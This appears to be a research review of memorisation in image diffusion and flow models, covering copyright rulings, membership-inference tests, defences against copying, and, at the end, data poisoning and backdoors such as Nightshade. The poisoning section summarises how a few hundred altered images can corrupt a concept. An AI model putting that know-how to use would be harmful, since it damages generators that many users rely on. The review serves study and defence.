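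Yin and colleagues show that flow matching does not prevent copying, as expected from its equivalence to diffusion. Their extraction rates can't be applied to a commercial generator, though, because their models had at most a few hundred training images per category. The effect of the filler may not carry over either, since Stable Diffusion 3 combines three text encoders. Outsiders also usually can't check a suspected copy from a closed model against its training set. Nasr and colleagues could not publish the images they extracted from Imagen because its training data are private.

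### Does the model contain a copy?

Stable Diffusion 1.4 has between five and six parameters for each training image, far too few to store every image. It can still reproduce some training images almost exactly, and lawyers disagree about whether this means its weights contain copies.

Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, explain that the legal consequences depend on what the model's weights contain. If they contain a copy of a protected work, making or downloading the model is an act of copying, even if nobody generates the work. If they contain only information from which the model can assemble the work, an output may infringe copyright but the model probably doesn't.

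Lemley and Cooper think courts in the United States, applying current law, will most likely find that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is easy to extract, though they consider this unsatisfactory as policy. Lemley has represented defendants in some of the lawsuits they discuss, including one against Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. Their article concentrates on language models, but the test would have odd results for image generators too. The same model could count as containing a copy of a picture that it generates from any starting noise, but perhaps not of one that it generates in 10 of 500 attempts with the exact caption.

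Courts in Europe have reached opposite conclusions. In *Getty Images (US) Inc v Stability AI Limited* (High Court, 4 November 2025), Mrs Justice Joanna Smith considered whether Stable Diffusion was an "infringing copy" of Getty's photographs under British law. She accepted that an intangible object such as a model could be one, but held that Stable Diffusion was not. In a passage quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory (2026), she found that the weights do not store the works and are "purely the product of the patterns and features" learned in training. A longer extract in Barry Sookman's *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty* (2025) shows that she considered the copying of photographs during development irrelevant to whether the model was an infringing copy.

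A week later, a Munich court found that ChatGPT's model did incorporate a copy of the song lyrics it had reproduced, as Lemley and Cooper recount.

The British ruling is weak evidence on the technical question. Chambers' *Getty Images v Stability AI* notes that Getty acknowledged that the weights do not store its photographs, so the parties did not dispute the point most relevant to the extraction experiments. Getty had also dropped its other main copyright claims by the end of the trial. Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI* explains that Getty could not show that any training took place in the United Kingdom, and that Stability had agreed to block the prompts behind the disputed outputs. The judge's finding concerned the works in the case and doesn't contradict the evidence that Stable Diffusion 1.4 reproduces some other training images.

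The ruling may not be final, because on 16 December 2025 the judge allowed Getty to appeal on whether the model is an infringing copy (Mondaq, *Getty Images v. Stability AI*). Getty would ask the Court of Appeal to find Stability liable at a hearing announced in Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* (2026). Getty is also suing Stability in the United States, where most of the training took place.

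## Can one tell whether an image was used in training?

A model tends to denoise its training images slightly better than other images of the same kind, even if it never copies them, and membership inference tests for that difference. The difference is often easy to detect in small models, but published tests can barely detect it for a single image in a large model trained on each image about once.

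### The basic test

The tester adds noise to a candidate image x, has the network predict the noise or the velocity, and converts the prediction to a denoised estimate x̂. An unusually small error ‖x − x̂‖² suggests that the image was in the training set. The tester needs images known not to be in the set to judge what is unusual, and can choose a threshold that only 1% of their errors fall below. Averaging the error over several draws of noise makes it less random.

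Researchers usually report the true-positive rate at 1% false positives, or the AUC. The AUC is the probability that the test ranks a random training image above a random image not used in training, so 50% is chance. The true-positive rate matters more for an accusation. Suppose 100 of an artist's 10,000 pictures were in a training set. A test with a true-positive rate of 50% at 1% false positives would flag 50 of them, but also 99 of the other pictures. About two thirds of the accusations would therefore be wrong.

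### Early results on diffusion models

The researchers who extracted images from Stable Diffusion also ran membership tests on their 16 small CIFAR-10 models. Each image was in the training data of about half the models, so the researchers could record its typical loss with and without training on it, then check which a new model's loss fitted better. This method identified 71% of training images at a false positive rate of 1%. It required white-box access to the model and enough computing power to train the comparison models.

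The test worked best between noising steps 50 and 300 of 1,000, which correspond to data shares between about 0.85 and 0.45 on Ho and colleagues' schedule. With very little noise, the network can denoise any image well, and with too much it can't denoise even its training images. *Membership Inference Attacks against Diffusion Models* (2023) also found that intermediate steps leak the most.

Some early results were even stronger. *Membership Inference of Diffusion Models* (2023) reported true-positive rates of 100% at a false-positive rate of 0.01%, although membership inference became harder as the training set grew. *Are Diffusion Models Vulnerable to Membership Inference Attacks?* (2023) warned that earlier studies had often trained their models on a tenth or less of the available data, which may have exaggerated overfitting.

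Newer tests do not need comparison models. Do and Alabi (2026), in *DIME*, start from the exact optimum for a finite training set, where the denoised estimate is a weighted average of training images. If Y is a training image drawn with those weights, its expected squared distance from the candidate x has two parts:

E‖Y − x‖² = ‖E[Y] − x‖² + E‖Y − E[Y]‖²

Earlier tests used only the first part, the reconstruction error. The second part measures how widely the contributing training images are spread. Suppose the training data are −1 and +1 and the candidate is 0. Their average is exactly 0, so the reconstruction is perfect even though 0 is not in the training set. The reconstruction error alone would wrongly identify 0 as a training image, but the spread of 1 shows that it is not. On CIFAR-10, a test combining both parts recognised 51% of training images at a 1% false-positive rate, using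 31 network evaluations per image. The tester needs grey-box access and some images whose membership is already known.

### The bell curve in flow models

Sesmat, Meseguer-Brocal and Peeters (2026), in *Where Flow Matching Leaks*, ran the basic test along the whole path from noise to data. Their main model was a transformer with 410 million parameters, trained on compressed five-second clips from about 150 hours of classical piano. They compared 5,000 training clips with 5,000 held-out ones at 11 data shares, with 100 draws of noise per clip, and calculated

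gap = (E_held-out − E_training)/(E_held-out + E_training)

where E is the average reconstruction error. The gap was close to zero at both ends of the path and peaked at 0.09 between λ = 0.5 and 0.6. At the peak, held-out clips had about 20% more error than training clips.

The same bell shape appeared with other music, celebrity faces and a U-Net. The peak rose from 0.06 to 0.12 as the model grew from 140 million to 880 million parameters, and it was lower for larger datasets. Training more often near λ = 0.5 raised the peak from 0.06 to 0.09, so training less often there might be a defence.

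To explain the gap, Sesmat and colleagues split the velocity x − ε into the average velocity v for the noisy sample x_λ and a residual that nobody could predict from x_λ alone. The two losses are then

held-out loss = A + R

training loss = A + R − 2G

A is the average squared difference between the network's prediction v̂ and v, R is the average squared residual, and G is the average inner product of v̂ − v with the residual. G is zero on held-out items because the network was not trained on their residuals. On training items, G is positive if the network has learned some of their residuals. If A and R are the same for both groups, the losses therefore differ by 2G, where G is the value for the training items.

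### Where a linear guess fails

Suppose every coordinate of the noise has variance σ₀² and every coordinate of the data has variance σ₁². The covariance between the velocity and the noisy sample is then λσ₁² − (1 − λ)σ₀² per coordinate. It is zero at

λ_peak = σ₀²/(σ₀² + σ₁²)

At this point the noisy sample is uncorrelated with the velocity, so the best linear guess of the velocity is the same for every sample. Sesmat and colleagues prove that G is largest here when the coordinates are independent Gaussians and a linear model is fitted by least squares. G is then about R/n for n training items, where R simplifies to σ₀²σ₁²/((1 − λ)²σ₀² + λ²σ₁²) per coordinate.

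However, the proof does not explain the measured bell curve. It concerns the difference between the losses, while the curve shows that difference divided by their sum. In the linear model, the expected loss is R(n − 1)/n on training items and R(n − 1)/(n − 2) on held-out ones. Dividing the difference by the sum gives 1/(n − 1) at every λ, so the curve would be flat.

The bell shape must therefore come from something the linear model lacks, and Sesmat and colleagues also give a less formal argument about nonlinear networks. Near the ends of the path, a linear rule predicts much of the velocity. Networks learn such rules early, and the rules work equally well on new data. Near the peak, the network has to use nonlinear features. It can't easily separate useful nonlinear structure from the residuals of individual items, because both average to zero and are uncorrelated with the noisy sample,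 so it learns some of each. In their experiments, the transformer's advantage over linear regression was largest near the peak and almost disappeared at the ends.

Rao and Moyer (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow*, found that their tests on small photographs worked best at λ = 0.5. Their explanation assumes that the data and the noise have the same variance, in which case the formula gives 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. Sesmat and colleagues calculated 0.52 for the piano clips, whose variance differs slightly from that of the noise. The two findings agree, because the formula gives the midpoint only when the variances are equal.

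If the noise has a variance of 4 and the data a variance of 1, the formula gives a peak at 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. The velocity has a total variance of 5, and the table shows how much of that variance a linear guess explains.

| Data share λ | Covariance of velocity and noisy sample | Velocity variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 80% |
| 0.5 | −1.5 | 36% |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 1 | 20% |

At λ = 0 the sample is pure noise, and this noise accounts for most of the velocity's variance. By λ = 0.8, the contributions of noise and data to the covariance cancel.

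In experiments the peak moves less than the formula predicts. When Sesmat and colleagues quadrupled the noise variance for the piano clips, the peak moved to between 0.6 and 0.7. They list a prediction of 0.59 for this run, but if the formula gives 0.52 with ordinary noise, it should give about 0.81 here. Rao and Moyer used artificial data whose variances ranged evenly from 1 to 100, with a noise variance of 1, and found the peak at 0.19. A version of the formula that allows different variances gives about 0.015. For celebrity faces even the predicted direction was wrong: the formula gave 0.45, but the peak was between 0.6 and 0.7. Sesmat and colleagues attribute this to strong correlations and extreme values in the compressed images. The formula explains reasonably well why the peak moves, but a tester should measure its position.

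### Correcting for simple images

A plain blue sky is easy to denoise whether or not the model has seen it, so a test based on raw error will tend to flag simple images. Rao and Moyer measured this bias with a version of the test that averages the predicted velocities over N draws of noise:

T = ‖x − (1/N) Σₙ v̂(λx + (1 − λ)εₙ, λ)‖²

Each velocity is meant to equal x − εₙ, and the noise averages towards zero, so the average velocity should be close to x. Among held-out CIFAR-10 images, T correlated at 0.83 with the size of the compressed image file. The researchers therefore divided T by the image's JPEG file size in bytes. The table shows the results with five draws of noise.

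| Dataset | AUC before | AUC after | True positives at 1% false positives, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 75% | 85% | 3% | 28% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 71% | 79% | 2% | 16% |
| TinyImageNet | 76% | 93% | 5% | 50% |

The correction matters most at low false-positive rates, probably because simple images from outside the training set had been using up the few false positives allowed. It partly replaces the older comparison models, which were used to compare each image's loss with the loss typical for that image. But Rao and Moyer say it does not apply to models that work in a latent space, as most large image generators do.

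### Leakage while the validation loss falls

Developers often stop training when the loss on held-out validation data stops improving. In the piano experiment, the gap at the peak began growing during the first passes through the data, while the validation loss was still falling.

The loss formulas show how a model can improve on new data while the difference between its held-out and training losses grows. Suppose R is 1 throughout. Early in training, A might be 0.30 and G 0.01, which gives a held-out loss of 1.30 and a training loss of 1.28. Later, A might fall to 0.10 while G rises to 0.05, which gives losses of 1.10 and 1.00. The difference has grown from 0.02 to 0.10. Averaging the loss over all noise levels makes this growth harder to notice, because the levels with little leakage dilute the difference at the others.

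In the early diffusion experiments too, the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate rose from 7% to nearly 100% as the FID improved. Stopping training before the validation loss rises therefore does not prevent membership inference.

Sesmat and colleagues turned the curve into a test by training a small classifier on the errors at all 11 data shares. Its AUC was 91% for the piano clips, compared with 67% when they used only the error at the peak. For celebrity faces the AUC was 65%, and the test recognised 15% of training images when it wrongly flagged 5% of the others. To train the classifier, they used 1,000 items known to be in the model's training data and 1,000 known not to be, which an artist would rarely have.

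### How much of this applies to large models?

These flow models were trained on small datasets. Rao and Moyer used between 3,000 and 50,000 images and trained for up to 500,000 steps, and the piano recordings make up about 110,000 clips. If the signal is inversely proportional to the number of training images, as in the linear theory, it would be 24,000 times weaker with 600 million images than with 25,000. Larger networks would offset some of this, but Sesmat and colleagues do not determine how much in systems such as FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3. They tested only models without text prompts.

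Liang and You (2024), in *Real-World Benchmarks Make Membership Inference Attacks Fail on Diffusion Models*, tested large diffusion models. Stable Diffusion 1.5 was trained for about one pass through some 600 million images, while the small models in earlier evaluations were often trained for hundreds of passes through their data. Earlier evaluations of Stable Diffusion were also flawed because they took training images from LAION, the web collection used to train the model, and outside images from MS-COCO, a research collection with a different mix of pictures. A test could therefore score well by recognising which collection an image came from.

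With those mismatched sets, three tests based on the training loss identified 21% to 31% of training images at a 1% false-positive rate. When Liang and You took the outside images from LAION as well, the tests identified only 1.3% to 1.6%, barely above the 1% expected from guessing. They also trained a classifier without access to the model, and on new images from the mismatched sets it identified 90% of the training images with 12% false positives. Success on those sets is therefore weak evidence of what the model has memorised.

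Tests that used the model's gradients did somewhat better on the matched sets, correctly identifying about 70% of training images but wrongly flagging 27% of the others. On fresh images from the same sets, the classifier without access to the model identified 46% of training images and wrongly flagged 39% of the others. The gradients may contain some information about membership, but the error rate is far too high to support an accusation that a particular image was used in training.

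The same concern applies to some newer results. Do and Alabi reached a 15% true-positive rate at 1% false positives on a larger model trained on ImageNet, but their images from outside the training set came from ImageNetV2, which other researchers collected later. The piano dataset keeps all performances of a composition in the same part of the split, so the result may depend more on whether the model was trained on that composition than on whether it was trained on a particular clip. A classifier without access to the model would help to measure the problem with ImageNetV2, but not the one with the piano dataset.

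### Tests that use only finished images

Most commercial services return only finished images, which reveal less about the training set than the network's predictions do. *Are Diffusion Models Vulnerable to Membership Inference Attacks?* compared 25,000 generated images with equally large sets of training and held-out images. The FID was 9.66 for the training set and 9.85 for the held-out set, so the generated images as a whole were hardly closer to the training set.

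Bohacek and Farid (2025), in *GenAI Confessions*, instead gave the generator the candidate image as a starting point and measured how far the results departed from it, finding that training images changed less. Their test recognised 74% of training images at 1% false positives, but the model was a copy of Stable Diffusion 2.1 that they had fine-tuned on only 100 street photographs. Each test split also contained only about 40 outside images, so a single mistake meant a false-positive rate of 2.5%. They had similar success with 74 training images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 10 from Midjourney, but the models were already known to reproduce these images, and the comparison images were AI-generated.

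In *Noise as a Probe*, Lian, Cai and colleagues (2026) also studied fine-tuned models. They used the public base model to invert a candidate image into starting noise, then had the fine-tuned model generate an image from that noise. The fine-tuned model reproduced its training images more accurately than other images. The method reached an AUC of up to 90% and recognised 21.8% of training images at a 1% false-positive rate. It needs no intermediate results, but it needs control over the starting noise, which many services don't offer.

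Fine-tuning on a small private collection is therefore a much greater privacy risk than one appearance in a huge training set. *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks on the Pre-training Data of Image-generation Models* (2026) confirms that earlier signals of membership are much weaker for pre-training data. It proposes a stronger signal, based on how the model denoises the candidate image when the tester alters the prompt.

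### What an artist or an auditor can prove

A positive result for one picture and a large deployed model is weak evidence that the picture was used in training, because the picture may be simple or the training set may contain a similar one. A negative result is even weaker evidence that it was not used, because a test with a true-positive rate of 1.3% misses almost 99% of training images. Liang and You add that a copyright claim requires showing substantial similarity between the works, which a membership test does not show. An extracted near-copy is much stronger evidence of both training and copying.

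An artist with thousands of pictures may be able to show more than an artist with one. In the matched test on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the best of the three loss-based tests had an AUC of 53.5%. That is useless for a single picture, but with 2,500 images on each side it is about four standard errors above chance. The cause could be a faint trace of training or a small remaining difference between the two sets. To rule out such a difference, the artist would need comparable pictures that the developer could not have used, such as unpublished work from the same period.

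*Membership is Ownership* (Jiang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of combined evidence instead to show that someone has stolen a model. The owner keeps part of the training set secret and counts how many of those images the suspect model denoises unusually well. With 5,000 images and a false-positive rate of 1%, about 50 would count as hits by chance, and just under 90 hits would give the required p-value of less than one in a million. The calculation depends on having the right false-positive rate for those particular images. The method also involves comparing the suspect model with independent ones, and it requires access to the suspect model's weights.

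An auditor working with the developer can test for this more reliably than an outside artist can. The developer can set aside randomly chosen images before training, which gives the auditor a properly matched comparison, and the auditor can measure the gap between the training images and the held-out ones at every noise level. This estimates how much the model leaks on average but doesn't prove whether any particular image was used. Do and Alabi also suggest using membership tests to check whether a developer has honoured a request to delete someone's data. If the test couldn't detect an image before the deletion, a negative result afterwards is no evidence that the model no longer retains it.

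## What reduces memorisation, and what does it cost?

Some defences against memorisation stop a model from generating visible copies of its training images. Others hide membership (whether a particular image was in the training set), which a model can reveal even if it never copies. A few bound the influence that any one image can have on the model. A strict bound limits both copying and membership disclosure, even under attacks that nobody has invented yet, but it tends to reduce image quality.

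### Changing the training data

Removing near-duplicates is the most obvious defence against copying. In *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared it with other defences on adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the larger SDXL. The adapters use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. People use LoRA to teach a model a new style or character from a few pictures. To provoke copying, the researchers added 50 target images to each training set and repeated each one 50 times.

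On celebrity faces with Stable Diffusion 1.5, removing the duplicates lowered the SSCD similarity between generated images and their targets from 0.93 to 0.53. On Pokémon pictures, it fell only from 0.76 to 0.65. Image quality hardly changed in either case. Part of the remaining similarity may be copying, since a model can memorise an image that appears only once in a set of about 800. But Pokémon pictures also resemble each other, which may raise the scores. A comparison with a model that never saw the targets would make the scores easier to interpret.

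A duplicate filter also has to catch edited versions of an image. It doesn't protect an unusual image that was never duplicated, and even when it removes all but one copy of an image, an attacker may still be able to tell that the image was in the training data.

Adding varied images of the same kind also reduced or delayed copying in the small flow models described earlier. The drawback is having to find more images, which may be impossible for a hospital with a few dozen scans of a rare disease.

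### Changing the training process

Early stopping sacrifices little image quality when the training set is large, because the model produces good images long before it starts copying training images. But it is a poor way to hide which images were in the training set. Rao and Moyer note that developers typically wait until the FID stabilises before stopping, and the flow models in their study had already memorised a moderate amount by then.

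Rao and Moyer's own defence changes how often training visits each noise level. Their membership tests worked best near λ = 0.5, so they replaced uniform sampling of λ with a U-shaped distribution:

p(λ) = α·(e^(−αλ) + e^(−α(1−λ))) / (2(1 − e^(−α)))

A larger α moves more training examples towards the ends of the path. With uniform sampling, 20% of examples have λ between 0.4 and 0.6. The researchers tried two values of α: 2, which lowers this share to 17%, and 4, which lowers it to 11%.

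On three sets of small images, the AUC of their membership test rose more slowly during training with U-shaped sampling, especially at α = 4. FID stayed the same or improved. Rao and Moyer plot these results but give no exact figures. They recorded the highest AUC over all values of λ, so the curves would also show leakage that had only moved to another noise level. However, they did not try combining errors from several levels, which worked best in the piano experiment. The method may also be harder to use in large generators, since the developers of Stable Diffusion 3 got better images by sampling the middle of the path more often, not less.

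Guo, Han and Wu (2026), in *Adaptive Diffusion Freezing*, instead skip certain images at certain noising steps during training. They split the training set into 10 subsets and train normally for five passes, recording how far the loss falls for each subset at each step. They treat a large fall as a sign of memorisation. The main training run then ignores 30% of the subsets at each noising step, preferably those with the largest falls, but can still use them at other steps.

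The defence was tested on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, a flow transformer, fine-tuned on a collection of everyday photographs. With the defence, the AUC of a gradient-based white-box membership test fell from 68.2% to 65.3%, and FID improved from 31.2 to 26.5. Two grey-box tests were close to chance even without the defence, so this experiment provides little evidence of how well it works against them.

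On CIFAR-10, choosing the subsets carefully gave more protection than skipping the same amount of training at random. It is not obvious why, since random subsets of several thousand images should have almost the same average loss. For individual images, the fall in loss correlated at only 0.23 with whether the membership test succeeded, so I would want a replication before relying on the selection step.

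### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a formal bound on the influence of any one training item. Let D and D′ be two training sets that differ in a single item, and let A be a training procedure that involves some randomness. A is differentially private with budget b if, for every set S of possible trained models,

P[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^b · P[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

where δ is a very small allowance for failure. (Most papers write the budget as ε, which here stands for noise.) With a small b, training with or without the item leads to almost the same distribution of models.

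The definition limits any membership test's true-positive rate to at most e^b times its false-positive rate, plus δ. At 1% false positives, the limit is about 2.7% for b = 1 and 20% for b = 3. For b = 5, a related inequality allows more than 99%, so the guarantee is of little practical use, even if real attacks succeed much less often. Repetition weakens the guarantee further. If an image appears 50 times, the budget for all its copies together can be 50 times as large, so developers should still remove duplicates.

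The usual method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. For each batch of B training items, it takes four steps:

1. Compute the gradient gᵢ of the loss separately for each item.
2. Clip any gradient longer than a limit C, by multiplying it by min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖).
3. Add up the clipped gradients, then add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every entry.
4. Divide by B and update the weights.

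Clipping limits how far one item can move the weights, and the noise hides its remaining effect. A separate calculation adds up the privacy loss over all the updates.

The loss in quality comes largely from the number of weights being trained. For p weights, the noise vector has a length of about σC√p. With σ = 1 and 100 million weights, that is 10,000C, while the clipped gradients of 1,000 images can add up to at most 1,000C. Training only an adapter with one million weights reduces the noise to 1,000C. Larger batches also help, but they need more computation.

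Yu and colleagues included a differentially private version of LoRA in their comparison. On Pokémon pictures with SDXL, it lowered similarity to the targets from 0.74 to 0.66. The aesthetic score, a neural network's estimate of how attractive an image is, fell from 4.87 to 4.40. Compared with differentially private LoRA, removing duplicates gave lower similarity in three of six combinations of model and dataset, and a better aesthetic score in all six. The test puts differential privacy at a disadvantage because each target appeared 50 times and the guarantee protects single items.

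Guo and colleagues also report that DP-SGD reduced image quality more than their method did at the same level of protection against three known membership tests. Unlike DP-SGD, their method doesn't guarantee any protection against other tests.

### Detecting a copy before it forms

A service can also intervene during generation without changing the model. At the start of generation, memorised captions make the difference between the model's predictions with and without the prompt unusually large. An earlier detector measured only the magnitude of this difference.

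Asthana and Belagiannis (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models through Anisotropy of the Log-Probability*, add its direction. At high noise, the log-probability curves about equally in all directions, and length is a good signal. At low noise it is anisotropic, meaning steep in some directions and flat in others, and length alone separates memorised prompts from ordinary ones poorly. But if both predictions lead to the same stored image, their difference d should point in nearly the same direction as the unprompted score s. The detector combines the two signals:

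M = c₁·cos(d, s) at almost zero noise + c₂·‖d‖ at the highest noise

c₁ and c₂ weight the two signals. Both terms use the same pure-noise input, so the first gives the network a false noise level. The method requires no denoising, but the researchers have only an informal explanation of why it works.

The table shows the share of memorised prompts that each detector found at 1% false positives, using one starting noise per prompt.

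| Detector | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2.0 | Time for 10 prompts (version 1.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the difference | 89.6% | 73.9% | 0.4 s |
| Sharpness of the log-probability | 90.8% | 74.0% | 5.4 s |
| Length and direction | 93.5% | 79.1% | 1.1 s |

The sharpness method did about equally well with four starting noises, so the new detector's clearest advantage is speed. The thresholds are uncertain because 1% of the 500 ordinary prompts is only five. If one prompt in 10,000 were memorised in real use, the new detector would raise about 107 false alarms on version 1.4 for each memorised prompt it found.

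False alarms matter less if the response is mild. Asthana and Belagiannis adjust the vectors that represent the prompt until M falls, and then generate the image as usual. Stronger adjustment makes the image less like the training image, but also less attractive and less faithful to the prompt.

In *Broken Memories*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) correct the image while it forms. They record the normal size of each denoising update from about 50 ordinary generations. Memorised prompts cause much larger updates, because guidance amplifies the difference between the predictions made with and without the prompt. When an update is outside the normal range, the sampler scales it back, briefly for mild cases and throughout generation for strong ones. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, this check detected memorisation with an AUC above 99.9%, and no memorised images remained after correction. The method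 adds about 0.01 seconds per image.

Anyone who downloads the weights can leave these defences out, and the weights still contain whatever the model memorised.

### Steering away from training images

Liao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Signed Rectified Flow*, steer generation away from the training images themselves. Their method, Data Repulsive Flow, combines the model's velocity v_model with v_train, the exact velocity field that would reproduce the training set:

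v = v_model + k·(v_model − v_train), where k = γr/(1 + γ − γr)

The developer chooses the strength γ, and the sampler updates the ratio r at each step. This ratio compares how probable the current noisy sample is under the training set with how probable it is under the model. At γ = 1, k is 0.05 when r = 0.1, 1 when r = 1 and 19 when r = 1.9. The push is therefore weak until a sample comes close to a training image, whereas ordinary guidance uses the same strength everywhere.

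In the exact theory, samples never enter regions where the training set dominates or a buffer zone around those regions. If the model's distribution is smooth, the theorem implies that the sampler reaches only 1/(1 + γ) of it, which is half at γ = 1. The practical version caps k and takes finite steps, so the protection and this loss of variety are both approximate.

Liao and colleagues tested the method on a rectified flow that generates 256 × 256 ImageNet pictures by category. For each of several categories, they generated 50,000 images and kept the 600 starting noises that produced the images closest to training images. At γ = 1, the method protected about as well as SPELL, an earlier repulsion method, and had an FID of 2.03, compared with 7.41 for SPELL.

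The change in similarity was modest. For footballs, the 5% of images closest to the training set were initially within an SSCD distance of 0.854, and this limit rose to 0.902 at γ = 7.5. Assuming feature vectors of unit length, this is a fall in cosine similarity from about 0.64 to 0.59.

The sampler also needs the training images. This is easy with about 2,600 stored images per category, including mirrored versions. With 4.2 million images, each evaluation took roughly a tenth of a second and the images filled 64 gigabytes of memory. At the same rate, 600 million images would need about 14 seconds per evaluation and 9 terabytes of memory. A large service could more realistically protect a short list of images. Repulsion might make it easier to detect whether an image was in the training set, since the sampler avoids the images it protects, but the researchers did not test this.

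### Filtering the weights

Yu and colleagues' own method removes memorised content from a LoRA adapter without using its training images or prompts. It splits the adapter's change to each weight matrix into separate components:

ΔW = Σᵢ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

Each component turns an input direction vᵢ into an output direction uᵢ with strength σᵢ. The method measures what share of uᵢ and what share of vᵢ lie within the main directions of the original model's weight matrix. It multiplies the two shares to get a score between 0 and 1. The hard version deletes components that score below the level expected from random directions, and the soft version multiplies each component by its score.

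The idea is that an adapter learns a general style by reusing directions the model already has, but needs new directions to store a particular picture. In an experiment that supports this, keeping only the high-scoring components reduced similarity to the targets to the level of the original model. Copying continued when only the low-scoring components were kept, and quality fell.

The table compares defences on Stable Diffusion 1.5 adapters trained on about 1,000 art images plus the repeated targets. The last column shows how well images match their prompts.

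| Defence | Similarity to targets (lower is better) | Aesthetic score | Match to prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83 | 5.78 | 31.45 |
| Removing duplicates | 0.71 | 5.70 | 31.30 |
| Differentially private LoRA | 0.69 | 5.55 | 30.90 |
| Adjusting the prompt's vectors | 0.72 | 5.63 | 31.05 |
| Guidance away from training images | 0.46 | 5.82 | 31.61 |
| Weight filtering, soft | 0.52 | 5.97 | 33.52 |
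| Weight filtering, hard | 0.49 | 5.77 | 33.47 |

Guidance away from training images reduced copying most, but it needs those images during sampling. Filtering reduced copying almost as much without them and did not seem to reduce quality. However, neither quality measure shows whether the adapter still produces the style it was made for. The soft filter weakens nearly every component of the adapter, which moves the model back towards the original. That alone could reduce copying and raise the quality scores. Weakening the whole adapter evenly by the same amount would be a useful control.

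The researchers also filtered 20 public adapters for FLUX, a flow transformer. Ten raters compared the results with those of four sampling defences and judged filtering the strongest for all 20. The raters assessed how well each method suppressed a copyrighted character or other protected subject, not whether it prevented copies of training images. Filtering also needs an original model for comparison, so it cannot filter that model itself.

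### Which defence serves which aim?

The table covers the tests described above. "Untested" means that those experiments did not measure the effect.

| Defence | Stops visible copies | Hides membership | Bounds influence | Test on a current flow transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing duplicates | Partly | Untested | No | None |
| Adding varied images | Partly, in small models | Untested | No | None |
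| Early stopping | Yes, with enough data | No | No | None |
| U-shaped sampling of λ | Untested | Partly, by delaying leakage | No | None |
| Skipping risky training combinations | Untested | Partly | No | Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, fine-tuned |
| Differential privacy | Partly | Yes, with a small budget | Yes | None |
| Detection and correction during generation | Yes, for known prompts | No | No | None |
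| Data Repulsive Flow | Partly | Untested | No | None for copying |
| Weight filtering | Partly, for adapters | Untested | No | FLUX adapters, judged by raters |

The detectors are harder to test on newer models. Asthana and Belagiannis could not test theirs on Stable Diffusion 3 because no collection of memorised prompts exists for it. Without one, a developer can measure how often a detector wrongly flags ordinary prompts, but not how many copies it misses.

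## How can tampered training data or weights control what a model generates?

Data poisoning changes what a model learns about a concept, so everyone who asks for that concept gets a wrong or damaged image. A backdoor is designed to change the output only when its trigger appears. An attacker can poison a model by controlling only some of its training images, but usually needs control over the weights to plant a backdoor.

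### Why a few images can be enough

To attack an image classifier, an attacker typically needs to control 5% to 20% of its training data. The same share of a large generator's training data would be tens of millions of images. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) argued that the number needed depends instead on how many training images show the targeted concept. In LAION-Aesthetic, a collection of 600 million captioned web images, more than 92% of nouns each appear in fewer than 0.04% of captions, or 240,000 images, and even "dog" appears in only about 0.1%.

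The researchers first tried images with wrong captions, such as cats labelled as dogs. They trained a model from scratch on a million images, of which about 2,260 related to each targeted concept. After they added 500 wrongly captioned images for a concept, human raters judged 82% of the model's images of that concept to be wrong.

Nightshade needs fewer images, and its captions match what people see in them. A poisoned picture still looks like a dog, but slight changes to its pixels make its internal features resemble those of another concept, such as a cat. Ordinary dog pictures vary so much that their effects on the weights partly cancel out, while the poisoned ones all shift the weights in the same direction. About 50 poisoned images gave a success rate of 70% to 80%, and 200 gave more than 84%.

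The number of poisoned images an attack needs depends on the size of the training run. Three of the four models, including SDXL, were already trained, and the researchers only updated them with 100,000 new images. If "dog" is as common in those images as in LAION-Aesthetic, about 100 of them would mention it, so 100 poisoned images would match the number of clean ones. For the model trained from scratch, the number of poisoned images needed was proportional to the number of clean images related to the concept, at an average of 2%. At that rate, a concept with 240,000 related images would need about 4,800 poisoned ones, which an organised group could still produce.

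The damage also spreads to related concepts. With 100 poisoned images, SDXL failed on the targeted concept 85% of the time, on the most closely related concepts 76% of the time and on distant concepts 5% of the time, which is within the normal error rate. A user therefore can't avoid the damage by asking for a "puppy" instead of a "dog". Poisoning 250 concepts with 100 images each raised SDXL's overall FID from 15.0 to 39.6, while a model that returns random noise scored 49.4. But this took 25,000 poisoned images alongside 100,000 clean ones, so it isn't poisoning with few samples.

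### How long Nightshade's effect lasts

Shan and colleagues found the poisoning hard to undo. They poisoned Stable Diffusion 2 with 500 images and then trained it further on 200,000 clean ones, but the attack still succeeded 84% of the time. Filtering out images with an unusually high training loss caught only 47% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged 10% of the clean ones. Replacing the captions with automatically generated ones reduced the success rate by less than 6%, because the captioning model still recognised the dog.

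A later defence, *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025), was much more effective. It detected 99.98% of Nightshade images with no false alarms, and also removed the poison. Since Nightshade is free to download, anyone can make pairs of clean and poisoned images. LightShed uses such pairs to train a network that extracts the added pattern, then subtracts that pattern from the image, as *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) explains. By contrast, the filters that Shan and colleagues tested looked only for general signs of poisoning.

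Developers can also make the model itself less sensitive to poisoned images. *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (2025) describes an autoencoder that resisted Nightshade even when the changes to the images were visible.

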